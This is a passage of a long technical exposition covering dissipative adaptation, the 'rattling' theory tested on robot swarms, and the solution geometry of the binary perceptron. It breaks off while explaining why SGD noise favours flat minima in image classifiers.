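⟨Q⟩ ≥ kT ln(g/δ) − TΔS_int.

Strictly, δ is the rate at which copying runs exactly backwards, which hardly ever happens. Real copies break down much sooner in other ways. Using the total rate of breakdown in the formula instead makes the limit lower than necessary, but still valid.

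A molecule that copies itself once an hour and lasts four years on average has a ratio of growth rate to decay rate, g/δ, of about 35,000. The natural logarithm of this ratio is 10.5, so if the internal entropy does not change, each copying must release at least 10.5kT of heat. If the molecule lasted a thousand times longer, this minimum would rise by 6.9kT. So for a given amount of heat, a fragile replicator can in principle grow faster than a durable one.

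To apply the limit to the bacterium *E. coli*, England estimated the chance that division would reverse from how rarely the bonds in proteins break by themselves in water. He concluded that a dividing bacterium releases at most about six times the minimum heat. The true minimum is probably higher than he estimated, because he ignored how unlikely it is that carbon dioxide would also turn back into oxygen.

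The formula applies only to something that can already copy itself. It sets the minimum heat that copying must release, but releasing heat does not cause copying. An electric heater releases plenty of heat and copies nothing. A sterile broth contains the same food as one with bacteria in it, and the second law would allow that food to become bacteria, but it does not.

### Does dissipation favour some structures?

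Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, used the same ratio of probabilities to look for a cause. They considered a driven system that starts in I and could end up in either II or III. Dividing the equation for one outcome by the equation for the other gives, after some approximations,

ln [P(I→II) / P(I→III)] = Δ ln Ω + ln [P(II→I) / P(III→I)] + Δ⟨Q⟩/kT − ΔΦ,

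where each Δ means the value for II minus the value for III.

The term with Ω is the contribution of entropy. The ratio of return probabilities reflects barriers, since a low barrier makes it easier both to reach an outcome and to come back from it. ⟨Q⟩ is the average heat released on the way to the outcome, and Φ increases with how much the heat varies from one history to another. If two outcomes have the same number of arrangements and the same chance of return, the more likely one is reached by histories that release more heat on average, with less variation.

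In what has become known as dissipative adaptation, an outside drive does work on a system. A burst of work can carry the system over a barrier it would otherwise hardly ever cross. If the system then loses that energy as heat, it has too little left to cross back. Over time, it should end up in configurations it reached by such one-way steps. These configurations should reflect the drive, because the drive determines which of them can absorb work.

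The other terms are difficult to hold equal. Suppose the histories leading to II release 10kT more heat than those leading to III. If everything else is equal, II is about 22,000 times as likely. But if the extra heat makes a return from II 22,000 times less likely, the two terms cancel and II has no advantage. Heat fixes only the ratio between the chance of reaching II and the chance of returning from it, so we cannot tell from the heat alone which of the two has changed.

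Perunov and colleagues acknowledge that the return probabilities depend on every transition the system can make. Anyone who knew all of those transitions could find the outcome by simulating the system. They reply that one can imagine dividing the configurations into groups that are equally large and equally easy to reach, but that differ widely in the heat released on the way to them. That may be so, but nobody has a general method for sorting the configurations of a real material in this way, so it is unclear which real systems should follow the rule. The heat in the formula is also only the heat released while a structure forms. A structure that absorbed a lot of work as it formed may absorb very little afterwards.

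### Robots that fall into step

In *Low rattling*, Chvykov, Berrueta and colleagues (2021), including England, tried a different quantity, which researchers can measure by watching a system for a few seconds. Their main experiment used small robots made of three links in a row, each 5.2 cm long, with a motor at each of the two hinges. The arms do not touch the floor, so a robot on its own flaps without going anywhere, but three robots inside a fixed ring push one another around.

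In the basic version, all three robots repeated the same four arm moves every two seconds, synchronised by a radio signal. They received no information about their own positions or one another's. They did not attract one another, and every arrangement had the same potential energy, so the Boltzmann distribution gives no reason to expect order. Before each ten-minute run, the robots moved at random for two minutes to scramble their positions. They still spent most of each run in one of several "dances", going through nearly the same positions cycle after cycle. Occasionally a dance broke up, and the robots moved irregularly until they fell into another.

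The explanation builds on the behaviour of particles in a fluid that is hot in some places and cold in others. Particles jiggle more in the hot places and leave them quickly, so they collect in the cold ones. Let D be the rate at which particles spread out from a given point. In the simplest case, their density p changes according to

∂p/∂t = ∇²(Dp),

and it stops changing when Dp is the same everywhere. The density is then proportional to 1/D, so a place from which particles spread a tenth as fast holds ten times as many. Chvykov and colleagues applied this reasoning to arrangements of the whole group, with flapping arms in place of heat. They assumed that the collisions are so complicated that the group moves from one arrangement to the next almost at random.

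To estimate how fast the robots leave an arrangement, the researchers described it by seven numbers that stay the same if the whole group turns. Starting from the arrangement q(0), they followed the robots for two to five seconds and calculated

v(t) = (q(t) − q(0)) / √t

at each moment t. In random spreading, the typical distance grows with the square root of time, and dividing by √t removes this growth. The covariance matrix C of these vectors records how widely they vary in every direction. Rattling is then

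R = ½ ln det C.

The square root of det C is proportional to the volume over which the vectors spread. A large but regular swing along a single line fills almost no volume, so rattling can be low enough for a dance to last even when the robots move a great deal.

The predicted probability of an arrangement is

p(q) ∝ e^(−γR(q)),

where γ is a constant close to 1 for large, disordered systems. If the vectors spread half as far in each of the seven directions, the volume falls by a factor of 2⁷ = 128. With γ = 1, the arrangement is then 128 times as probable.

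In simulations, plotting the logarithm of probability against rattling gave a roughly straight line. Its slope was close to the predicted value with 15 robots but not with three. In simulations with less friction, Chvykov and colleagues fitted their data with γ = 3.1, which would turn the factor of 128 into 3.4 million. Rattling therefore seems to predict the ranking of arrangements better than their exact probabilities.

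The evidence from real robots covers only the most probable arrangements, because the robots spent very little time in the others. The rest of the line comes from a simplified simulation that treats the robots as thin jointed lines. The finding that 0.1% of accessible arrangements account for more than 99% of the probability also comes from simulated robots.

### Changing the drive

The theory also predicts what happens when the arms move differently, which is a harder test than fitting a line. Chvykov and colleagues programmed two arm patterns, A and B, and found that they led to largely different dances. They then switched between the two at random. An arrangement should have low rattling under the mixture only if it has low rattling under both patterns, and the theory gives approximately

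1/p(A+B) ∝ 1/p(A) + 1/p(B).

Suppose one arrangement has a relative probability of 100 under both patterns, A and B, and another has 100 under A but 1 under B. Under the mixture, the formula gives 50 for the first and 0.99 for the second. In the experiment, the robots settled into the arrangements common to both patterns, and the measured probabilities followed the formula.

The researchers also replaced some of the programmed moves with random ones. As the share of random moves rose, the dances gradually broke down. When all the moves were random, simulated robots spread almost evenly over the available arrangements. Reducing friction had a similar effect. When the team put the robots on a loose layer of small plastic beads, the robots kept sliding after each push, which disturbed the dances.

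Order also weakened as the group grew. In simulations of 15 robots, no dance involving the whole group was apparent, though groups of three or four neighbours moved regularly for several cycles before losing the pattern. A larger group has more ways to disturb any given pattern, and the difference in probability between the most and least likely arrangements shrank. This seriously limits the explanation of complex structure, which involves many parts.

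### Long visits and frequent visits

It may seem obvious that a system spends most of its time in the states it leaves slowly. Calvert and Randall (2023), in *A local-global principle for nonequilibrium steady states*, showed when this is true and when it is not. They modelled a system as jumping at random between separate states. The exit rate w of a state is the total rate of jumps out of it, so a visit lasts 1/w on average. If v is the share of all visits that go to the state, its share of the time is

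π ∝ v/w.

The logarithm of w corresponds to rattling. It is local, because one can measure it by starting the system in a state and timing how long it stays there. The share of visits depends on routes through the entire system, so it is not local.

For example, a system with many states might leave one at a rate of 1 per second and another at 10 per second. An average visit then lasts 1 second in the slow state and 0.1 seconds in the fast one. If the system visits both equally often, the slow state accounts for 10/11, or 91%, of the time spent in the two. If it visits the fast state 20 times as often, the slow state accounts for only a third of that time, although each visit to it still lasts ten times as long on average.

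Calvert and Randall also calculated how well exit rates predict time shares across a whole system. Let r be the spread of ln v divided by the spread of ln w, and let c be the correlation between ln v and −ln w. The correlation between the logarithm of the time share and −ln w is

ρ = (1 + cr) / √(1 + 2cr + r²).

If visits are unrelated to exit rates (c = 0) and vary as much as they do (r = 1), ρ is 0.71. If visits vary only a fifth as much as exit rates, ρ rises to 0.98. It becomes negative only when c is below −1/r, where slow states receive so few visits that the longer time spent on each visit cannot make up for it.

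In simulated networks of 1,024 states with random jump rates, the correlation was higher when the rates ranged over many orders of magnitude, because exit rates then varied much more than visits. It was lower when each state was linked to only ten others instead of to all of them. Even when the correlation is close to 1, the probabilities of individual states can be far from their predicted values.

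*Correlation thresholds in the steady states of particle systems and spin glasses* (Calvert and Randall, 2025) describes simple systems in which the prediction fails completely. In one, two particles move clockwise round a ring of sites. Each particle jumps at a rate of α^y, where y is the number of empty sites between it and the particle ahead. If α is above 1, a particle jumps faster when it has more room ahead. The particles then tend to stay far apart, and for long rings the correlation between rattling and probability is about 0.97 in strength, with the predicted sign. If α is below 1, a particle jumps faster as it gets closer to the one ahead, so the two spend most of their time next to each other. Almost all the slow states are now ones in which the particles are far apart, which rarely happens, and the correlation is about as strong but has the opposite sign.

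Their other example is a spin glass, the type of disordered magnet that Bryngelson and Wolynes used as a model for proteins. Several choices of jump rates give it the same Boltzmann distribution. If the rate depends on the energy of the state the system is leaving, visits to low-energy states last longer, and rattling predicts probability almost perfectly. If the rate depends on the energy of the state the system is entering, the system visits low-energy states often but leaves them quickly, because their neighbours also tend to have low energy, and the correlation is close to −1. Calvert and Randall proved this for large systems at high temperature. Both versions have the same probabilities, so rattling must depend on the rule for moving between states as well as on the states themselves.

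### Why no local property is enough

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in the 1970s that no local property of states can determine their probabilities in every non-equilibrium system, because a change in one region can alter the relative probability of states in another. For example, a system might have three states in a row, A, M and B. From either A or B, it jumps to M after one second on average. If it then goes to A half the time and B half the time, A and B are equally probable. If it goes to A nine times in ten, A becomes nine times as probable as B, even though the rates of jumping out of A and B have not changed.

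At equilibrium, this would require a change in energy. The balance condition P(M) W(M→A) = P(A) W(A→M) ties the ratio of the two jump rates to the energy difference between M and A. Lowering the barrier between them speeds up jumps in both directions by the same factor. To speed up only the jumps towards A, one would have to lower the energy of A relative to M. A drive that acts on the system while it is in M can speed up only those jumps without changing either energy.

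Landauer's argument leaves room for rules that hold under particular conditions. Calvert (2026), in *Boltzmann-like occupation of nonequilibrium steady states on dense disordered networks*, proved that low rattling becomes exact in one large class of systems. The model has N states, and the rate of jumps from state j to state i is

W(j→i) = e^(E_j) X_ij,

where E_j belongs to the state being left and X_ij is a random factor for that particular jump. The network is dense, meaning that each state has direct jumps to a sizeable share of all the others. The random factors must have finite variance, so that a few huge values do not dominate.

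As N grows, the random factors average out, and the exit rate of state j comes close to e^(E_j) times a constant shared by all states. Because so many routes lead to each state, each also receives nearly the same share of visits, 1/N. The share of time spent in a state is therefore inversely proportional to its exit rate, which makes it proportional to e^(−E_j), as in the Boltzmann distribution. The relative error goes to zero for all states at once, even when every jump is one-way and the system is very far from equilibrium. Measuring only the time shares would therefore not show that energy was flowing through the system.

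This result does not cover the three robots in a ring. They cannot jump from one arrangement to any other, since they have to pass through the positions in between, so their network of arrangements is sparse. The success of rattling for the robots is therefore still partly an empirical finding.

Calvert also tested another proposed general rule, that steady states produce entropy as slowly as possible. Prigogine had shown that this holds for certain systems close to equilibrium. In 2025, K. J. Ray and A. B. Boyd conjectured that it is nearly true of large dense networks even far from equilibrium, because entropy production in their largest simulations was only about 10% above the minimum. Calvert's model contains counterexamples. If E_i = 2 ln i, so that the time shares fall off as 1/i², expected entropy production exceeds the minimum by a factor that grows at least as fast as N/ln N, where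 N is the number of states. N/ln N is about 145 for a thousand states and 72,000 for a million. How close a network comes to the minimum depends on how the values of E vary, so near-minimal entropy production cannot be a general law even for dense networks.

### Lasting is not the same as working

A configuration with low rattling tends to last, but it need not be complex or perform a function. Robots that cannot reach one another stay where they are, so on an open floor the most persistent arrangement would be scattered robots flapping in place. Only the ring prevents this. The dances have more structure, though they perform no task, and some of that structure comes from the program the researchers wrote for the arms. Of the four programs they compared, the one that gave each robot its own fixed pattern produced the most concentrated steady state. They suspect that even more complicated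 programs might leave no low-rattling arrangements.

Michael Wong, Carol Cleland and colleagues (2023) proposed a law that covers both persistence and function, in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*. It concerns functional information,

I = −log₂ F,

where F is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform a function at least as well as a given standard. This is Adami and LaBar's measure expressed in bits, and replication in BFF requires about 25 of them. According to the proposed law, the functional information of a system increases if many of its configurations undergo selection for one or more functions. Wong and colleagues count mere persistence as a function, so they apply the law to minerals and stars as well as to organisms.

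Critics object that the measure depends on which function an observer chooses, and that nobody can calculate it for something as complicated as a cell because finding F requires counting all possible configurations. The law may also be circular. If the function is persistence, the law is close to the statement that lasting things accumulate.

The Avida populations that earned a reward only for EQU never evolved it, but their programs did become faster at copying themselves, so their functional information for copying may have risen. If a defender of the law can choose the function after seeing what improved, the law does not predict whether EQU will evolve.

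## The binary perceptron: solutions that simple algorithms can find

A neural network has a task, unlike the robots in the ring. The binary perceptron is the simplest network that shows how a local rule can find rare solutions. It is a single artificial neuron whose weights can only be +1 or −1.

The perceptron takes N inputs, each +1 or −1, multiplies each by its weight and outputs the sign of the sum. A learning problem consists of P random patterns of N inputs, each with a correct output chosen by coin toss. Training has to find weights that give the correct output for every pattern. The correct outputs follow no rule, so the perceptron can only memorise them.

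A given setting of the weights classifies a random pattern correctly with probability one half, so each pattern rules out about half of the settings. With N = 1,000 and P = 500, a random guess succeeds with probability 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹. Solutions are still numerous, because on average 2⁵⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ settings classify all the patterns correctly.

In general the average number of solutions is 2^(N−P), but this overestimates how many patterns a perceptron can store, because a few unusual sets of patterns have very many solutions and raise the average. *Algorithms and Barriers in the Symmetric Binary Perceptron Model* (Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and colleagues, 2022) shows this by comparing the average with the predicted limit. The average suggests a limit of N patterns, but in 1989 the physicists Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard calculated that solutions normally disappear at P/N ≈ 0.833,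 the perceptron's capacity. With 1,000 weights and 900 patterns, for example, the average is still 2¹⁰⁰, but a typical set of patterns has no solution.

Mathematicians have taken decades to confirm this number. Ding and Sun proved in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (2018) that the capacity is at least 0.833, and Huang proved in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (2024) that it is at most 0.833. Each proof assumed a condition that only ordinary numerical calculations supported. Shmalo claims in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (2026) to have verified both conditions with computer calculations that strictly bound rounding errors, but nobody has yet reproduced or peer-reviewed that work.

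### Weights as spins

Krauth and Mézard used methods that physicists had developed for spin glasses, the disordered magnets that also served as a model for proteins. In the simplest description, each atom has a spin s that points up (+1) or down (−1), and the energy is

E = −Σ J_ij s_i s_j,

where the sum runs over all pairs of atoms. If J_ij is positive, the pair lowers the energy by pointing the same way, and if it is negative, by pointing opposite ways. In a spin glass these numbers are random and fixed. Suppose that spins 1 and 2 should agree, 2 and 3 should agree, but 1 and 3 should differ. No arrangement satisfies all three pairs, which is frustration in its smallest form. A large spin glass has an enormous number of low-energy valleys, and a slowly cooled sample usually gets stuck in one of them.

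*From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (Zecchina and Perrupato, 2026) reviews how the same mathematics applies to learning. The weights replace the spins, the random patterns replace the random forces, and the energy is the number of misclassified patterns. Setting a weight to +1 helps classify about half of the patterns correctly and hurts with the rest, so the patterns conflict much as pairs of spins do.

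Physicists compare two configurations by their overlap,

q = (1/N) Σ W_i W′_i,

which is 1 if the two sets of weights are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The fraction of weights that differ is d = (1 − q)/2.

### Isolated solutions, successful algorithms

A rough calculation shows why a typical solution has no close neighbours. Suppose there are 500 patterns and 1,001 weights, so that no sum is exactly zero, and assume that the sums are spread as they would be for weights that solved the problem by luck. A typical sum is then about 30, but around 25 of the 500 patterns have a sum only 1 away from zero on the correct side. Flipping one weight moves every sum by 2, in the wrong direction for about half of the patterns, so it misclassifies about 13 of those 25. The chance that a flip misclassifies none is roughly one in 350,000, and there are only 1,001 weights to try. At a fixed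 P/N, the number of new errors per flip grows as √N, so an error-free flip is even less likely in larger perceptrons.

This estimate covers only single flips. The physics calculation in *Entropy landscape of solutions in the binary perceptron problem* (2013) finds that typical solutions are a distance proportional to N apart. In 2021, two groups of mathematicians proved this for a similar model, the symmetric binary perceptron, in which every sum must lie between −κ√N and κ√N for a chosen number κ. Almost all of its solutions are isolated, however few patterns there are per weight.

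The landscape thus resembles the golf course in Levinthal's paradox, but with exponentially many holes. It also has exponentially many local minima, where the perceptron still makes errors but flipping any single weight doesn't reduce their number. A search that flips weights at random and favours fewer errors gets stuck in these minima. Simulated annealing, which runs such a search while gradually lowering a temperature, takes time that grows exponentially with N.

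Yet several simple algorithms can solve the problem. *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) lists four that work up to P/N between about 0.69 and 0.75, in a time almost proportional to the size of the input. At a ratio of 0.75, a perceptron with 1,000 weights stores 750 patterns. In the two simplest algorithms, each weight is the sign of a hidden whole number. When the perceptron misclassifies a pattern, the hidden numbers move a step in the direction that would correct the error, so evidence from many patterns can build up before a weight changes sign. Each step uses only one pattern and the current state of the weights.

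### Counting neighbours

Baldassi and colleagues started from a solution that one of these algorithms had found, flipped weights at random, and kept only the flips that produced another solution. This random walk reached distances proportional to N, which would be impossible from an isolated solution. They also estimated the number of solutions at each distance and found that it grows exponentially with N. The algorithms were finding solutions in large connected clusters that the standard calculation had missed.

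The standard calculation missed them because it counts every solution equally, and isolated solutions vastly outnumber the others. To bring out the clusters, let 𝒩(W, d) be the number of solutions that differ from the solution W in a fraction d of the weights. The local entropy is

S(d) = (1/N) ⟨log 𝒩(W, d)⟩,

where the average runs over sets of patterns and over the chosen solutions W. Baldassi and colleagues chose those solutions by giving each one a weight of 𝒩(W, d)^y, which leads to the free energy

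F(d, y) = −(1/(Ny)) ⟨log Σ 𝒩(W, d)^y⟩.

Here the sum runs over all solutions and the average over sets of patterns. This is the Boltzmann distribution again, with −log 𝒩 as the energy and y as the inverse temperature. When y is zero, all solutions count equally, and raising y favours those with many neighbours.

Suppose a problem has 10⁴⁰ isolated solutions and a cluster of 10²⁰ solutions, each with 10¹⁵ solutions nearby. If each isolated solution counts as its own single neighbour, the total weights are as follows.

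| y | Isolated solutions | Cluster | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁰ | 10²⁰ to 1 for isolated |
| 1 | 10⁴⁰ | 10³⁵ | 100,000 to 1 for isolated |
| 2 | 10⁴⁰ | 10⁵⁰ | 10 billion to 1 for the cluster |

In the real calculation, Baldassi and colleagues raised y to the largest value at which their approximation stayed consistent. They found dense regions of solutions at every ratio P/N below capacity, although these regions shrink as the ratio rises. With 1,000 weights, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to flip ten of them. According to *Clustering of solutions in the symmetric binary perceptron* (2019), nearly every such change at the core of a dense region gives another solution.

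Counting typical solutions therefore wrongly predicts which solutions the algorithms find, although it gives the right capacity and correctly describes a solution drawn at random. Most solutions are isolated, but the algorithms return solutions from connected regions, which hold an exponentially small share of all solutions. Volume therefore does not explain learning in the binary perceptron, although it predicted which RNA shapes evolve.

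If the traps come from guiding the search by the number of errors, a search that maximises local entropy instead should avoid them. Baldassi and colleagues built one that changes the weights at random and accepts or rejects each change according to an estimate of the number of solutions nearby. It avoided traps up to a ratio of at least about 0.65, and its running time grew almost in proportion to N. This is good evidence that the dense regions are accessible, but it does not explain how the simplest algorithms reach them, because those algorithms do much less calculation than estimating local entropy requires.

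### Why crowded solutions generalise better

With random answers, there is nothing to learn beyond the stored patterns. Physicists therefore also study a version in which a second perceptron, the teacher, supplies the answers. If the trained weights have overlap q with the teacher's, the probability of an error on a new pattern is

p = (1/π) arccos q.

An overlap of 0.8 gives an error rate of about 20%, and 0.9 gives about 14%. Baldassi and colleagues found that the algorithms' solutions make fewer errors on new patterns than typical solutions do, and that their error rates closely match the prediction for dense regions. The teacher, however, is isolated and makes no errors. Solutions with many neighbours therefore generalise better on average, but a solution can generalise well without them.

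Margins partly explain this. A solution's margin is the distance between zero and its closest sum. If every sum is at least 11 from zero on the correct side, any five weights can flip without causing an error, since five flips move a sum by at most 10. For the same reason, the solution gives the same answer for a new pattern that differs from a stored one in only a few inputs. Zecchina and Perrupato describe the dense regions as many smaller clusters that have merged, each around a solution with a large margin. Large-margin solutions are rarer than typical ones and lie closer to one another.

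Baldassi and colleagues extended one of the algorithms to a network with several layers and trained it on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. The network had about ten million binary weights, learned all the training images and misclassified 1.25% of new ones. A random walk from this solution again passed through a large connected cluster, but the solutions it reached later generalised worse than the one the algorithm had found.

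### A proof that covers five patterns per thousand weights

The evidence so far comes from simulations and from physics methods that have not been fully proved. Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) proved part of this account in *Binary perceptron*. When P/N is low enough, both the ordinary and the symmetric perceptron have a cluster of solutions that stretches almost from one end of weight space to the other, and an efficient algorithm finds it.

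Their algorithm divides the weights into blocks and sets the first block arbitrarily. It then picks the patterns whose sums most need correcting and sets each weight in the next block by a majority vote among those patterns. It repeats this with fewer patterns and a smaller block each time. Because the first block is arbitrary, flipping a weight there and rerunning the later rounds gives another solution. Abbe and colleagues showed how to fill in the steps between such solutions so that they form one connected cluster.

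Jeong Han Kim and James Roche published an older algorithm of this type in 1998. It has the best guarantee that Gamarnik and colleagues cite for the ordinary perceptron. It provably works up to a ratio of 0.005, or five patterns for 1,000 weights, whereas algorithms without a proof can handle about 750 patterns for the same number of weights.

### Where the algorithms stop

The best algorithms reach their limit at a ratio of about 0.75 to 0.77, well below capacity (Stojnic 2025, *Binary perceptron computational gap*). Baldassi and colleagues found that the dense regions change near the same point. Up to a ratio of about 0.77, local entropy rises steadily with distance from the core until it reaches the level of typical solutions. Above that ratio, the rise breaks off. They suspect that the dense cores, previously part of one huge connected structure, become separate and hard to find. Stojnic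 obtained a close value, 0.7764, by a different mathematical method. However, his link between that number and the speed of algorithms is a conjecture, and a better algorithm could still get closer to capacity.

Clusters alone cannot explain the limit, because Abbe and colleagues also proved that the symmetric perceptron has clusters with a diameter proportional to N up to capacity. Gamarnik and colleagues therefore studied which distances between solutions are possible. A problem has the overlap gap property if any two good solutions are either close together or far apart, never in between.

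For example, suppose that no two solutions differ in between 10% and 40% of their weights, even if they solve partly different sets of patterns. We run an algorithm on one set, then replace the patterns a few at a time until the whole set is new, and rerun the algorithm after each change. Solutions to two unrelated sets differ in about 50% of their weights. If the algorithm is stable, meaning that a small change in the patterns changes only a few weights, the difference between its current result and its first solution must move from 0% to about 50% in small steps, and at some point it must be close to, say, 25%. No solution exists at that distance from the first, so the algorithm must fail on at least one of the sets.

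Gamarnik and colleagues proved a stronger version, which forbids certain distances within groups of several solutions, for the symmetric perceptron. Solutions exist up to

P/N = −1 / log₂ Prob(|Z| ≤ κ),

where Z is a standard normal random number. For small κ, the best algorithm with a guarantee works up to a constant times κ², and stable algorithms fail above a constant times κ² log₂(1/κ). With κ = 0.01, solutions exist up to a ratio of about 0.14, while κ² is only 0.0001 and κ² log₂(1/κ) is about 0.0007. The two limits on algorithms are therefore much closer to each other than to capacity.

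The match is less complete for larger κ. At κ = 1, the formula gives a capacity of about 1.82, and local entropy predicts that algorithms fail above roughly 1.58. *Ultrametric OGP* (2026) reports that the ratios at which researchers have established an overlap gap still differ significantly from this prediction.

### Easy problems with an overlap gap

An overlap gap rules out stable algorithms but is weaker evidence against others. *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property* (Li and Schramm, 2024) shows this for the problem of finding the shortest route between two points in a random network. Two nearly shortest routes are almost always either the same or nearly separate. If they shared half of their links, the remaining halves would form a short loop, and random networks have few short loops near any given point. Changing a few links can also replace the shortest route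 with a completely different one, so a stable algorithm is unsuitable. Standard algorithms find the route quickly because they do not have to move gradually from one route to another.

Researchers already knew of another exception, systems of equations about whether sums are odd or even. Elimination, the method taught in school for simultaneous equations, solves these quickly despite the gap. Many had dismissed this case as a peculiarity of algebra, but that explanation doesn't apply to the shortest-path problem. *Overlap Analysis of the Shortest Path Problem* (2025) reports that the gap disappears when the same problem is stated differently, so the gap depends on the formulation as well as on the underlying task.

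Li and Schramm also point out that the usual proofs rule out only algorithms that succeed with extremely high probability. Later work has strengthened the conclusion for some problems, and the overlap gap coincides with the known limits of algorithms in many cases, such as finding a large set of unconnected points in a random network. It is therefore a useful warning that local rules like those that train the perceptron may fail, but it is not a general test of whether a problem is hard.

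### More weights, other networks

Adding weights can make learning easier even when the patterns stay the same. Zecchina and Perrupato describe a network that passes its inputs through N fixed random units and trains only the binary weights on their outputs. If N is too small, no solution exists. As N grows, solutions appear, but at first they are isolated or in separate clusters, and none of the algorithms in the review's comparison finds one. With still more weights, the clusters merge into one large connected region and the algorithms succeed. Even then, isolated solutions that generalise poorly remain exponentially more numerous than those in the connected region.

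A network of N neurons that feed back into one another behaves similarly. Each neuron adds J times its own state to random inputs from all the others, and its new state is the sign of the total. A fixed point is a state of the network that this rule leaves unchanged. On average there are [2Φ(J)]^N of them, where Φ(J) is the probability that a standard normal number is below J. With J = 0.5 and 1,000 neurons, that is about 10¹⁴¹, but the network's state keeps changing chaotically and doesn't reach one. Dense clusters of stable fixed points join up when J exceeds about 0.1, and specialised algorithms can then find them. Above about 0.8, the network's own dynamics reaches them too, though Scardecchia (2025), in *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, reports that this second threshold depends on network size.

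Most neural networks have continuous weights, so they have no exact equivalent of flipping a single weight. *Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) found the same division between isolated solutions and rare dense regions when weights could take more than two values. Scardecchia's review of earlier work describes a continuous version in networks with one or two layers, which have a few wide, flat minima of the loss and far more narrow ones. Zecchina and Perrupato caution that the geometry of continuous models can be more complicated.

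Networks with wide hidden layers are harder to analyse. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, calculated how well such a network can at best learn from a teacher network of the same design when it has about as many training examples as weights. With enough examples, the best solution changes abruptly as its hidden units begin to match the teacher's, first in the early layers and then in the deeper ones. For some teachers, training algorithms settle on worse solutions, which the theory also predicts. The theory describes networks after training but does not explain how an algorithm moves among solutions during training.

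## Image classifiers: why training finds rules that generalise

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and outputs a label such as "cat" or "truck". It often has millions of weights, which can take any value, unlike those of the binary perceptron. Engineers train it by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), where each step moves the weights down the slope of the loss on a small random batch of training images. A network trained this way usually generalises, meaning it also labels most new images correctly.

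### The same network can fit noise

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings.

| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
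|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small Alexnet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three plain layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

SGD fitted randomly drawn labels almost perfectly, although the probability of such labels all being correct is 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. Training took only a few times longer than with the true labels, but accuracy on new images fell to about 10%, the level of guessing. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network learned over 95% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

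In classical learning theory, a network generalises because it can represent only a limited family of rules, so success on the training images is unlikely to be luck. But *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that a network limited in this way would have failed to fit the random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels for n images of d pixel values each. For CIFAR-10, that is only about 100,000 parameters. Penalties that favour simple rules don't explain generalisation either. Adding weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, raised Inception's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 86.03%.

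So we need to explain why a local rule reaches low loss at all and why, when the labels are real, it finds a rule that generalises instead of one that only memorises.

### Why training rarely gets stuck

A network with just two weights, a and b, shows much of what happens. It multiplies its input by a and then by b, and it should return an input of 1 unchanged. Its loss is

L = ½(ab − 1)².

At a = b = 0 the slope is zero, but raising both weights together lowers the loss, while raising one and lowering the other increases it. This is a saddle point, and almost any small disturbance lets gradient descent leave it. With three weights in a row, the curvature there is also zero, so escape is slower. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) notes that deeper networks can have saddles of this kind.

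A local minimum curves upwards in every direction. If a coin toss decided whether the surface curved up or down in each of 100 directions, only about one flat point in 10³⁰ would be a minimum. Real curvatures are not set by coin tosses, but physicists found a similar pattern in spin glasses. At high energies, nearly all the points where the slope vanishes are saddles, and most minima lie at low energies. In 2015, Anna Choromanska and colleagues applied this result to neural networks. If it holds there, gradient descent seldom gets stuck at a high loss.

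The spin-glass model assumes that its variables are independent and that many parameters are redundant. Huang and Deng stress that nobody has verified these assumptions for practical networks. Measurements show that networks with high error tend to have more directions of downward curvature. This agrees with part of the model's account, but it is stronger evidence for the model's conclusion than for the model itself.

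Other results do not depend on spin glasses. *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard, 2026) reviews proofs that, under certain assumptions, every local minimum of an overparameterised network is as good as the best one. Such a network has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data. Extra units help partly because a minimum of a narrow network can become a saddle in a wider one, where there are new directions to move in. The assumptions matter because some practical problems do have poor local minima.

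In the small example, every pair with ab = 1 has zero loss, so the solutions form curves rather than isolated points. In larger networks, renumbering the units of a hidden layer leaves the output unchanged, and a layer of 512 units has more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ possible orders. If two networks start from different random weights, the straight line between their solutions usually crosses a region of high loss, but researchers have found curved paths along which the loss stays close to zero. After they matched up the units of the two networks, the loss often barely rose even along the straight line.

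Huang and Deng cite a proof that in sufficiently overparameterised networks of a common type, all the best solutions belong to one connected region. In the binary perceptron, by contrast, typical solutions are isolated. Connectedness helps explain why training reaches low loss, but the region contains solutions that memorise as well as solutions that generalise, so something else must determine where in it training ends up.

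### Noise as a temperature

One candidate is the noise in SGD. If θ stands for all the weights, each step is

θ → θ − η ∇L_B(θ),

where η is the learning rate and L_B is the loss on a batch of S images. The slope on the batch differs from the slope on the full training set by a random error, whose variance is proportional to 1/S. Suppose that this error were equally strong in every direction and at every point, with variance c/S. For small η, the weights would then settle into a Boltzmann distribution e^(−L/T) with an effective temperature of

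T = ηc / (2S).

Doubling the learning rate doubles this temperature, and doubling the batch size halves it.

At such a temperature, flat minima have an advantage. If the loss near a minimum has curvature h₁, h₂ and so on in its various directions, the minimum's free energy is, up to a constant,

F = L + (T/2) Σ ln hᵢ.

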